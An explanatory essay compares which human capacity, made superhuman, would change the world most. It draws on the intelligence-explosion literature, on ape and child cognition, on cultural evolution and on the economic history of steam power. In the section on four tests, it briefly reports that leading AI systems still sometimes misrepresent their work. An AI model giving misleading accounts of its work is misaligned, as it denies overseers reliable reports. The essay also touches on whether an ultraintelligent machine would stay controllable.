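# Intelligence, Speed or Strength: Which Human Capacity Would Change the World Most if Made Superhuman

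## What the question asks and how to compare capacities

Intelligence, speed and physical strength are capacities, meaning general abilities used in many different tasks. This thought experiment asks which of the three would change technology and society most if engineers could raise it far above the human level and leave the other two alone. A capacity is superhuman when it goes well beyond what the best unaided person can do, as a forklift truck's strength exceeds a champion weightlifter's. The question is also practical, because machines have multiplied human strength and speed since the Industrial Revolution and now do a growing share of mental work.

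### The three capacities

Strength is the easiest capacity to define. It is the force a body can exert and the work it can do by exerting that force for hours.

Speed covers at least three abilities. Speed of movement is how fast people and goods travel. Speed of messages is how fast news, orders and prices spread, which since the telegraph has not depended on anyone moving. Speed of thought is how fast a mind reasons. Strictly, this means serial speed, the rate at which one mind completes thoughts that must come in order, like the steps of a proof. A thousand people thinking in parallel have more thoughts in a day, but they do not finish such a sequence any sooner.

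Many definitions of intelligence include speed of thought. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions. One, signed by 52 experts, describes "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Another, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counts time among the limited resources that intelligence uses well. Classifying fast thinking as speed makes speed a far stronger candidate. It is safer to consider serial speed separately from quality of thought, which is how good the thoughts are regardless of their pace.

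Definitions in the same collection also differ more deeply, over whether to define intelligence by mental ability or by success in reaching goals. The 52 experts describe cognitive ability, regardless of its results. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence by success, as skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in one's own society. Legg and Hutter's own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", is also based on success.

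The choice of definition changes the answer. Of two engineers with equal cognitive ability, one backed by a construction firm will achieve far more of her goals than one in a prison cell. If intelligence means getting results, then cranes, money and allies start to look like part of it, and choosing intelligence means choosing whatever helps people achieve their goals. Legg and Hutter reduce the problem by requiring success across many environments, so that one lucky setting counts for little, but a strong body also helps in many environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) more sharply defines an intelligent agent as one that makes the fullest use of the knowledge and resources it has, even if it fails. Only the cognitive definition, the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems, leaves open the question of how much intelligence accomplishes.

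Even the cognitive sense of intelligence can be broad or narrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. It is easier to argue that this broad set of abilities would change the world than that higher scores on reasoning tests would.

### One person, everyone, or a machine for sale

In one of the thought experiment's three versions, a single person has the superhuman capacity. A superhumanly strong docker unloads ships faster than his colleagues, but adds little to a port that already has cranes. A superhuman runner can carry messages quickly, but a telephone call is faster. A superhumanly intelligent person could do more, because other people can use a discovery without using it up, though she would still have to sleep, raise money and persuade others.

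In another version of the question, everyone has the superhuman capacity. Advantages over other people then cancel out, but gains against nature remain. If everyone became twice as strong, wrestlers would keep the same ranking, but the harvest would come in sooner. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale with intelligence, at least as tests measure it. The preface to *The Emerging Role of Intelligence in the World of the Future* puts the rise in IQ during the twentieth century at 30 points, and adds that society seems no better able to deal with problems such as air pollution and climate change. This is weak evidence about superhuman ability, because a 30-point rise is within the human range and nobody knows how the century would have gone without it.

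The capacity may also exist as machinery that people can buy and copy. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind, unlike a child, can start with everything its predecessors knew, and that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. The number of such minds matters as much as their ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers; such companies now employ thousands. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord objects to treating such growth as growth in intelligence. He calls it a "labour explosion" when the same computers run more copies of equally able systems.

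A fair comparison uses the same version of the scenario for each capacity. If one strong man were compared with a million copies of a machine mind, the copies would win whatever their talent, because there are so many more of them.

### Bottlenecks and measures of gain

A bottleneck is a slow step or scarce input that limits the whole result, however fast or plentiful the others are. If a job takes one hour of digging and one hour of carting the earth away, digging ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. Even a superhuman who dug infinitely fast could only halve the time, to 60 minutes, because the carting would still take an hour.

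An elasticity is the percentage by which an outcome rises when one input rises by one per cent. Digging takes half of the original job, so digging one per cent faster raises the rate of finished jobs by about half a per cent, an elasticity of 0.5. Once digging is ten times faster, it takes six of the job's 66 minutes, and the elasticity falls to about 0.09. An elasticity that economists measure among ordinary workers can therefore be a poor guide to what a superhuman worker would add.

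The elasticity need not fall, however, because more of one input can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, a digger with time to spare might choose a site that leaves less earth to cart. If such substitution kept the elasticity at 0.5 no matter how fast the digging became, there would be no ceiling.

| Digging speed | Rate of finished jobs if carting always takes an hour | Rate of finished jobs if the elasticity stays at 0.5 |
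|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times higher | 3.2 times higher |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 times higher | 10 times higher |
| 1,000,000 times faster | just under 2 times higher | 1,000 times higher |

Much of the dispute about superhuman intelligence is about which column is closer to the truth. Magnus Vinding leans towards the ceiling in *When Machines Improve Machines*. He argues that if a million times as many agents worked on better software, the production of hardware and energy would soon become the limit.

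Growth accounting helps to interpret the historical record by dividing an economy's growth among its sources. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year. Machines and buildings grow by 4 per cent and earn a third of national income, while labour grows by 1 per cent and earns the rest. Weighting each input's growth by its share of income attributes 1.3 points of growth to capital and 0.7 to labour. The remaining point is total factor productivity, the growth that more labour and capital do not explain. It includes the effects of better methods, but also those of good harvests and measurement errors, so it is at best a rough measure of human ingenuity.

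The social saving of a technology is the extra cost society would bear if it had to use the next best one instead. If a railway carries 10 million tonnes a year at £1 a tonne and canal boats would charge £1.50, the social saving is £5 million a year. This method avoids crediting the railway with all the freight it carries, but it also leaves out the towns and trades that exist only because of the railway.

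### Four tests for a capacity

One way to compare the capacities is by how far tools already exceed the human level in each. Cranes lift more and aircraft travel faster than any person can, and radio signals cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Where people have such machines, a superhuman body adds little. For intelligence, the comparison is changing quickly because AI is improving. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take a few seconds. The same systems still sometimes misrepresent their work and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

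A capacity's effect on the world also depends on how many valuable tasks use it. Strength is useful in farming, building, haulage and war, but matters little in drafting a contract. Almost all paid work uses intelligence, but more intelligence would not always improve the result much. A bus driver needs some intelligence, for example, but a genius would not finish the route any sooner.

Other factors also limit those tasks. Chan and colleagues expect AI to bring very large changes overall, but concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress significantly, because experiments and regulation take time and specialised materials need supply chains.

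The last test is whether the capacity can be used to build the others. An engineer can use intelligence to design a crane or an aircraft, but strength alone cannot design anything. Intelligence therefore has an indirect effect that a direct comparison leaves out. However, a crane needs a designer, steel, fuel and the accumulated knowledge of earlier builders, so it is easy to double count by crediting the whole machine to each of them.

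All four answers depend on the date. A landowner who wanted a canal in 1700 was short of muscle above all, but a landowner today can hire an excavator. Evidence about what a capacity did in the past can therefore mislead us about what more of it would do now.

### Where the question comes from

The modern discussion starts with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people would one day set a machine to designing a better machine, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave a fuller argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine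 could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would not need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

Later writers often drop Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vinge quotes the condition in full in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He also quotes Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

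Good's argument takes the last of the four tests to its limit, since it describes a capacity that can be used to increase itself, but it does not establish how large each increase would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates why the size matters with a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if that number is below one, grows steadily if it is slightly above one, and explodes if it is far above one. The corresponding number for intelligence is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and nobody has measured it directly.

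Ord writes the loop as an equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the capability of AI systems, t is time and k is a constant. Growth is slower than exponential when r is below 1 and exponential when r equals 1. When r is above 1, capability rises without limit as a definite date approaches. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects reality to follow the curve that far. He also shows that such growth requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero, so any step with a fixed minimum duration rules it out, as in the carting problem.

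Chan and colleagues cite estimates of a related quantity, the returns to research effort, which measures whether a growing AI workforce would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if this quantity exceeds 1, and the central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates rest on limited data, and they imply acceleration only after full automation and if no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automation had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, but they thought the newest systems were probably getting close. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers growth assumptions of this general kind poorly supported.

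Good wrote of an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom instead uses the term superintelligence, which he defines as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain.

A separate literature covers human enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of a person's functioning beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity. By this definition an enhancement need not be worth having; their example is sweat glands that sweat more. For any proposed enhancement, they also ask why evolution has not already produced it. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was hard for hunter-gatherers to supply but is easy for people with plenty of food.

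Several positions have developed from these beginnings. Bostrom calls human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, and Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the human brain as evidence of large returns to intelligence. Students of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent, give most of the credit to shared learning. Advocates of narrow tools expect most of the benefit to come from machines that each do one thing very well. Vinding and others who stress physical inputs expect energy, hardware and materials to limit progress however clever the designers are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects great gains from intelligence, within limits imposed by other factors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked how closely power follows intelligence. The case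 for strength and speed rests mainly on the historical record, since engines, railways and telegraphs transformed whole economies long before any machine could reason.

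## Why humans and not stronger animals came to dominate

Lions, elephants and gorillas are stronger than people, yet people decide how much land these animals have left. Writers who consider intelligence the most powerful capacity often start from this fact. Yudkowsky made this argument in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

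### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky begins with an arms race in which predators evolved teeth, claws and muscle while their prey evolved shells, horns, venom and camouflage. Every advance eventually met a counter, so no species won outright. Human ancestors had none of these weapons. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies could not produce steel or the heat to melt metal. An observer judging by bodies alone would have dismissed the idea that such animals could cause a nuclear explosion or alter DNA. Humans did both, far too quickly for biological evolution to be the cause. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain made the difference.

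He also answers the objections that intelligence is no match for a gun and that success takes money and charisma. He points out that human brains invented guns and money, and that charisma comes from the brain too. He therefore uses "intelligence" to mean everything that separates a human mind from a mouse's, not just skill at chess or exams. He infers that an artificial intelligence could do a great deal over the internet before anyone built it a robot body.

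The argument holds only if human bodies contributed little to human dominance, human minds differ from animal minds mainly in intelligence, and that difference produced the tools.

### Muscle, endurance and hands

The chimpanzee is a natural comparison for strength because it is one of our two closest living relatives. Experiments in the 1920s suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men of the same body mass. *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* (2022) questions those figures because the methods were flawed and nobody replicated the results.

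O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, reviewed the available data and estimated that chimpanzees are about 1.5 times as strong as humans relative to body mass. They also tested single muscle fibres and found that those of the two species contract in similar ways, but the mix of fibres differs. About 67 per cent of the chimpanzee's are fast-twitch fibres, which contract powerfully but tire quickly. In computer simulations, a chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times as much force and power in movement as a human muscle of similar size.

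A pulling test produced a larger gap. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports that 42 humans managed only a little over half the pull of five chimpanzees and six macaques. A commentary, *Jocks versus Geeks*, cautions that the apparatus may have given the species different leverage and that the animals were pulling for food. The sample of chimpanzees was also very small.

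These ratios are relative to body size, and chimpanzees are usually lighter than men. At 1.5 times the strength per kilogram, a 50 kg chimpanzee would only be as strong as a 75 kg man. This may explain why one early study, which *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* (2025) cites, found no difference in absolute strength.

The chimpanzee is therefore poor evidence about superhuman strength. The elephant is a better example, since it is many times as strong as a person and has never developed technology. However, an elephant also cannot plan a bridge or a canal, so it shows only what great strength does without invention.

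The human body has advantages of its own. O'Neill and colleagues propose that our lineage lost power over the past seven or eight million years because natural selection favoured repetitive movement that uses little energy. Human calf muscles consist mostly of slow-twitch fibres, which tire slowly. *Through Time and Across Traits* summarises the endurance-running hypothesis, which holds that long-distance running shaped the human genus by helping our ancestors pursue prey and reach carcasses. People also throw far better than chimpanzees, with enough force and accuracy for a hunter to wound an animal from a safe distance.

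Running and throwing would have helped on a savanna, but they do not explain how people survived Arctic winters. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) doubts any explanation that depends on one behaviour, such as using projectile weapons, because a single behaviour is unlikely to have lasted through the millions of years in which the brain grew.

Hands were probably more important. Pinker notes that grasping hands and upright walking came before the expansion of the brain in the fossil record. An ancestor who could imagine a better tool could therefore also make and carry it. A dolphin with an engineer's mind still could not light a forge. The body contributed to human success mainly by giving intelligence a way to act on the world.

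### Apes and young children on the same tests

Human brains are about three times as large as those of great apes. If larger brains make people better at every kind of thinking, young children should outperform apes on all mental tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared this prediction with the alternative that children are at first ahead only in the social skills they need to learn from other people.

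Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 children in a German city. The children were two and a half years old, too young for writing or arithmetic to have had much influence. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

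| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Despite their equal physical scores, the children and chimpanzees did better at different tasks. Children were better at tracking a reward that the experimenter moved out of sight, and at three tasks that required judging cause and effect before touching anything. Chimpanzees were better at following a reward when containers changed places, adding quantities and using a stick to reach a reward. The children did better in five of the six social tasks.

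The results count against the idea that humans start life with a uniformly better mind, but they have several weaknesses. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to interpret another species' gestures, although they had grown up around people. The children had also been using language for about a year. Human physical reasoning could also mature later. Testing children at two and a half cannot show how much of adults' ability to design engines, which chimpanzees lack, comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of teaching.

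*Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that humans' social lead over other apes may originate in the first year of life. Young chimpanzees can explore by themselves, but human babies can hardly move, so they spend their time watching the people who care for them.

Such tests probably also miss much of the ability that later lets people build aircraft. Chimpanzees equal children on the physical half, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens performed much like great apes on a similar set of tasks.

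### The cognitive niche

Pinker defends a more biologically detailed version of Yudkowsky's view. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a role in the ecosystem in which they overcome other species' defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating.

Humans have an advantage partly because they can adapt faster than other species. A plant takes many generations to evolve a poison, and an antelope to evolve faster legs, but within a lifetime a person can invent a trap or a way to cook the poison out. Plants and animals can respond only through natural selection, so they fall further behind. Pinker mentions that prehistoric humans are thought to have driven many large animals to extinction soon after reaching new lands.

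His example of such reasoning is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a particular cloud of insects, smoked it with material from old termite nests and sealed the exits where smoke escaped. After digging several holes in the wrong places, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo at once. Older generations had handed down some of the technique, and the hunters improvised the rest.

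Pinker credits the joint evolution of intelligence, language and cooperation rather than isolated geniuses. In his theory, each made the others more useful. Someone who teaches fishing keeps the skill, unlike someone who gives away a fish. Language therefore makes every discovery more valuable by letting one person's insight serve a whole group. Pinker nevertheless thinks the practical benefits of reasoning, cooperating and communicating are enough to explain how the human mind evolved, without giving cultural evolution a primary role.

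Timing is a difficulty for this view. People with modern behaviour lived in Africa by 70,000 years ago, but nearly all the machines in Yudkowsky's story are from the last few centuries. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited cognition and no cultural learning. Pinker accepts that evolved abilities are not enough for modern science and government. He argues that people had to develop these over history by applying concepts such as space and force to abstract subjects. So even on his account, a capable brain took a very long time to produce most of what now makes humans powerful.

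### Starving explorers and forgotten tools

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains human success, because no one could work out alone how to live in even one difficult habitat. The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, for example, lived through winter months that average between −25 and −35 °C. They needed tailored caribou-skin clothing with waterproof seams, snow houses with entrance tunnels that kept in the heat, stone lamps that burned seal fat, and harpoons for catching seals at their breathing holes. They had no wood suitable for a long bow, so they made short bows and strengthened the backs with woven sinew.

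European explorers provide a natural experiment. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition at King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Inuit have raised families in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd points out in *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

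Franklin's and Amundsen's expeditions differed in more than local knowledge. Franklin had far more men to feed, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning weakened his men, and they had little reason to learn to hunt while their stores lasted. Disasters are also better known than expeditions that coped. Even so, local knowledge very likely made some difference.

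Groups can also lose knowledge. Boyd and colleagues cite Tasmania, where they believe tools became simpler after the island lost contact with mainland Australia. Henrich attributes the loss to the island's small population. Most people who copy a difficult skill do it slightly worse than their teacher, and a small population has fewer learners who might do it better, so the skill can decay without anyone becoming less intelligent.

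The Tasmanian case is disputed. Wood and skin rarely survive in the ground, so archaeologists see only part of what people made. Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because a change in climate or diet made them less useful, in which case the simpler toolkit was a sensible choice.

Boyd and colleagues consider the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland the best-documented example. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the group's older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). The Polar Inuit remembered all three and needed them, but after forty years they still could not make them. As a small community recovering from a disaster, they may have had little time for experiments. In about 1862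 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

### How knowledge accumulates

Boyd and colleagues argue that culture would not make a population better adapted if it only saved people the effort of learning for themselves. They are answering a reply that a supporter of the cognitive niche might make, that culture is simply an easy way to spread the discoveries of intelligent people. Suppose a good hunting technique brings in 10 units of food and working it out takes effort equal to 3, so that an independent learner gains 7. Someone who copies the technique gains the full 10, so copying spreads. As it does, more people copy from others who were themselves copying, and their information is more likely to be out of date when conditions change. Copying keeps spreading until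 the average copier also gains only 7, which is what everyone gained before anyone copied.

Culture has to improve knowledge as well as spread it, and Boyd and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People can experiment when the evidence is clear and copy when it is not. They can start from a good bow and make small changes, which is much easier than designing one from nothing. They can also combine the best features of several people's bows without knowing why any of them work. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), Richerson and Boyd argue that this allows a population with fairly weak individual intelligence to produce things that no single genius could invent.

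The two theories differ most clearly over whether people understand their own technology. Boyd and colleagues mention Fijian women who all follow the same food taboos, which protect them from toxic fish during pregnancy, but give different reasons for them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which can cause serious harm over many years in amounts too small to taste. Traditional processing removes the cyanide, but a person who reasoned only from taste and immediate effects might skip much of that processing and be poisoned slowly.

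Other inventions involve both reasoning and luck. After West Greenland hunters got guns, their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, and then attached a wooden plate modeled on a European ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly and, out of embarrassment, hid it below the waterline, where it turned out to steady the kayak. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Reimer's reasoning started the process, but he did not foresee the solution.

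### The wheel experiment

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) reproduced this kind of process in a laboratory. Participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping rail by moving four weights along its spokes. According to the French research agency CNRS, the wheel is easier to turn when the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more when its centre of mass is higher.

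The participants formed "generations", each building on the results of the one before. To test their understanding, Derex and colleagues asked them to predict how the wheels in each of ten pairs would compare. In five pairs, the wheels differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and in the other five, they differed in the position of the centre of mass. Before the experiment, the researchers registered the cultural-niche theory's prediction that the wheels would become faster over the generations but understanding would not improve.

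The results supported it. Small improvements accumulated even though participants' understanding of the physics did not improve. Letting participants pass on their theories did not noticeably change the pace of improvement. Most theories were too simple and dealt with only one conspicuous feature of the wheel, and people who inherited them explored fewer arrangements.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can improve a device they do not understand, but the device was a wheel with four weights, which they could adjust in small steps, and each trial quickly gave a clear score. Many important technologies cannot be developed this gradually. Nobody could have arrived at a nuclear reactor by making small changes to a stove. The experiment also does not show that a correct theory would be useless. The theories that failed to help were mostly wrong, and an engineer who understood both effects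 could have chosen a fast arrangement almost immediately.

### More intelligence in a species that already has culture

The two sides are partly explaining different things. Pinker wants to explain how the human mind evolved, whereas Boyd and colleagues want to explain how people came to live almost everywhere. The disagreement also depends partly on what counts as intelligence. If intelligence includes the ability to learn, then an exceptional ability to learn from other people is part of it, and evidence for the cultural niche is also evidence that a mental capacity was decisive.

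Intelligence and culture may also have increased each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, whose species is sociable in the wild, solved problems better than their more solitary Bornean relatives. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve greater intelligence, although comparing two species is weak evidence for a general rule. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, give more weight to social structure. They argue that skills spread and combined because hunter-gatherers moved between camps and cooperated with people outside their families.

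However, we can't tell from this evidence what superhuman intelligence would add, because that would require a comparison in which intelligence rises while culture stays constant. Apes and humans differ in brain size, language, social learning and hands all at once. Franklin's crew and the Netsilik differed greatly in knowledge, but were presumably about equally intelligent.

Another threefold increase in brain power therefore cannot be expected to repeat the jump from apes to humans. Part of that jump may have come from crossing the threshold at which knowledge begins to accumulate, which a species can do only once. If progress now depends mainly on many people making many trials, a cleverer individual might speed it up only modestly.

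There is also good reason to expect more from a superhuman mind today, because it would start with libraries, laboratories and billions of people to trade with, none of which existed when human intelligence evolved. An AI system that has learned from human writing would also start with these advantages. It would not lack other people's knowledge as Franklin's men did, at least where that knowledge has been written down, though it might still lack the practical skill that a Netsilik hunter learned by watching. A better theory could also replace much trial and error, as it would for the engineer with the wheel.

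The evidence on strength is more one-sided, because neither theory attributes much of human dominance to muscle. But animals are an imperfect guide here too, because elephants have no engineers to apply their strength, while humans already had engineers when they gained the strength of the steam engine.

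## What happened when machines multiplied human strength

Steam engines, motors and turbines have already given people far more strength than any superhuman body could. Economic history is therefore the closest thing to a test of superhuman strength. The test is imperfect because science, trade and schooling advanced over the same centuries, and because an engine lacks the hands and eyes that a strong person would have.

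### From muscle to turbines

Power is the rate of doing work, measured in watts. Lifting a 10 kg sack by a metre every second takes about 100 watts, which is as much as a person can keep up for long. Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* puts sustained human effort at 50 to 100 watts, and that of a horse, ox or water buffalo at 400 to 800. The extra power transformed farming by cutting the time a strong man needs to till a hectare from about 400 hours by hand to about 65 with a pair of oxen. But the animals needed food, and in 1910 American farmers still used about a fifth of their land to feed them.

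In *World History and Energy* (2004), the energy researcher Vaclav Smil traces the increase in power from draught animals to power stations. The last column of the table divides his figures by 100 watts.

| Source of power | Steady power | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Good horse, eighteenth century | 700 watts | 7 |
| Average water wheel, 1700 | under 4 kilowatts | under 40 |
| Average engine built to James Watt's design | 20 kilowatts | 200 |
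| Largest stationary steam engines a century later | 1 megawatt | 10,000 |
| Largest modern steam turbine | 1.5 gigawatts | 15 million |

A one-gigawatt power station produces a billion watts, as much as ten million people working steadily at 100 watts each. Replacing it around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 30 million people. Even 100 watts is a generous estimate, since the University of Houston puts a labourer's output over a whole day at a twentieth of a horsepower, or about 37 watts, which would nearly triple both numbers.

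Smil calculates that the power of the strongest single source of steady work increased about 15 million-fold over 10,000 years, and that more than 99 per cent of the rise came in the twentieth century.

Before engines, anyone who needed more power had to gather more people or animals. Smil estimates that 20 to 100 adults could together sustain 1.5 to 8 kilowatts. Crews of this size put up stone monuments on nearly every continent, but no ancient civilisation manufactured goods on a truly large scale. Plentiful muscle may even have delayed better machines. Smil thinks cheap slave labour limited the use of water wheels in the Roman world.

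### Coal and the limit set by land

The historian Tony Wrigley called the world before coal "the organic economy". Campop (2024), a Cambridge group that studies population history, explains that nearly all the energy in people's food comes from plants, eaten directly or through grazing animals. Plants also fed oxen and supplied firewood. More muscle power therefore required more fields and more heat required more woodland, so the two competed for land. Writing for the economics website VoxEU, Wrigley connects this limit with the economists Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who expected scarce land to eventually hold down living standards and profits. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make that condition permanent.

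Smil calculates how the supply of wood limited iron production. In the early eighteenth century a typical English furnace made about 300 tons of iron a year. Each ton of iron took at least 8 tons of charcoal, and each ton of charcoal took 5 tons of wood, so one furnace used 12,000 tons of wood a year. Woodland cut and left to regrow yielded 5 to 10 tons per hectare a year, so the furnace needed roughly 2,000 hectares permanently. Making a million tons of iron a year with charcoal would have taken at least a quarter of the British Isles. Britain passed a million tons a year in the mid-1830s by smelting with coke, a fuel made from coal, and some of its forests began to grow back.

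In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley's main question is why the Industrial Revolution did not soon come to a halt. He argues that annual plant growth could never have supplied the energy for large-scale iron and steel production or for a railway system. Coal made both possible because it holds the energy of plants that grew over millions of years.

But coal eased a shortage of heat long before it powered machines. According to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, when people burned it for heat. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, the first to turn coal into useful mechanical work on any scale, came about a hundred years later. Some of what Wrigley credits to coal is therefore not evidence about strength, because greater muscle power could not have melted ore.

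### Steam's share of economic growth

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how many percentage points a year steam contributed to growth in British output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | negligible | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | negligible | 0.02 |
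| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

At its height, steam contributed only 0.41 points a year, compared with 0.68, by the same method, for computers and telecommunications in the United States between 1974 and 1990. More than two-thirds of steam's contribution in its best period came from railways and ships, which made transport faster as well as more powerful. The stationary engines in mills and mines, which most directly replaced muscle, never contributed more than 0.14 points a year.

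Crafts's figures, compounded over 150 years, come to about 29 per cent more output per worker. Over almost the same period, the steam power installed in Britain, excluding transport, rose more than 1,900-fold, from 5,000 to nearly 10 million horsepower.

The effect was much smaller than the increase in power because steam's share of national income, which determines its weight in the calculation, was small. Between 1760 and 1800 steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but steam engines accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of national income, so the extra engines contributed about 0.004 percentage points (0.1 per cent of 4.3). Between 1870 and 1910 horsepower per worker grew slightly more slowly, at 3.9 per cent a year, but the income share had reached 2.2 per cent, so the contribution was 0.09 percentage points.

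Crafts then adds the social saving from cheaper power. At constant prices, a horsepower cost about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by the 9.7 million horsepower in use gives nearly £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of national income. Spread over forty years, that is another 0.05 points a year.

### Why the gain came decades after the engine

Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that its main effect on productivity came about eighty years later. Few engines existed at first. The University of Houston estimates that English makers had built only 2,000 steam engines by 1800, fewer than 500 of them Watt's. Steam did not equal water as a source of power in Britain until 1830.

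Early engines were also expensive to run. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt cut this to 12.5 pounds, but a mill beside a good river often still had no reason to switch to steam. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure steam engines needed only 5 pounds of coal, but they also needed stronger boilers. They did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked. By 1870 the yearly cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8.

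Steam took even longer to replace sail at sea, because an inefficient engine needed so much coal on a long voyage that it left little room for cargo. The change was not complete until the 1880s, when cheap, high-quality steel made lighter hulls possible.

Even cheap power was of little use without machines for it to drive. As late as 1870, mining and cotton accounted for almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used it. Crafts cites the historian von Tunzelmann, who found that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile production for forms of power other than steam.

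Electricity removed one of the remaining obstacles, the shafts and belts that carried power from steam engines to factory machines. These wasted power and caused accidents. Smil describes how electric motors let each worker control the power at his own machine. American manufacturers made the change in about three decades, and by 1929 electric motors provided over 80 per cent of their mechanical power.

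### Main cause of growth or one input among several

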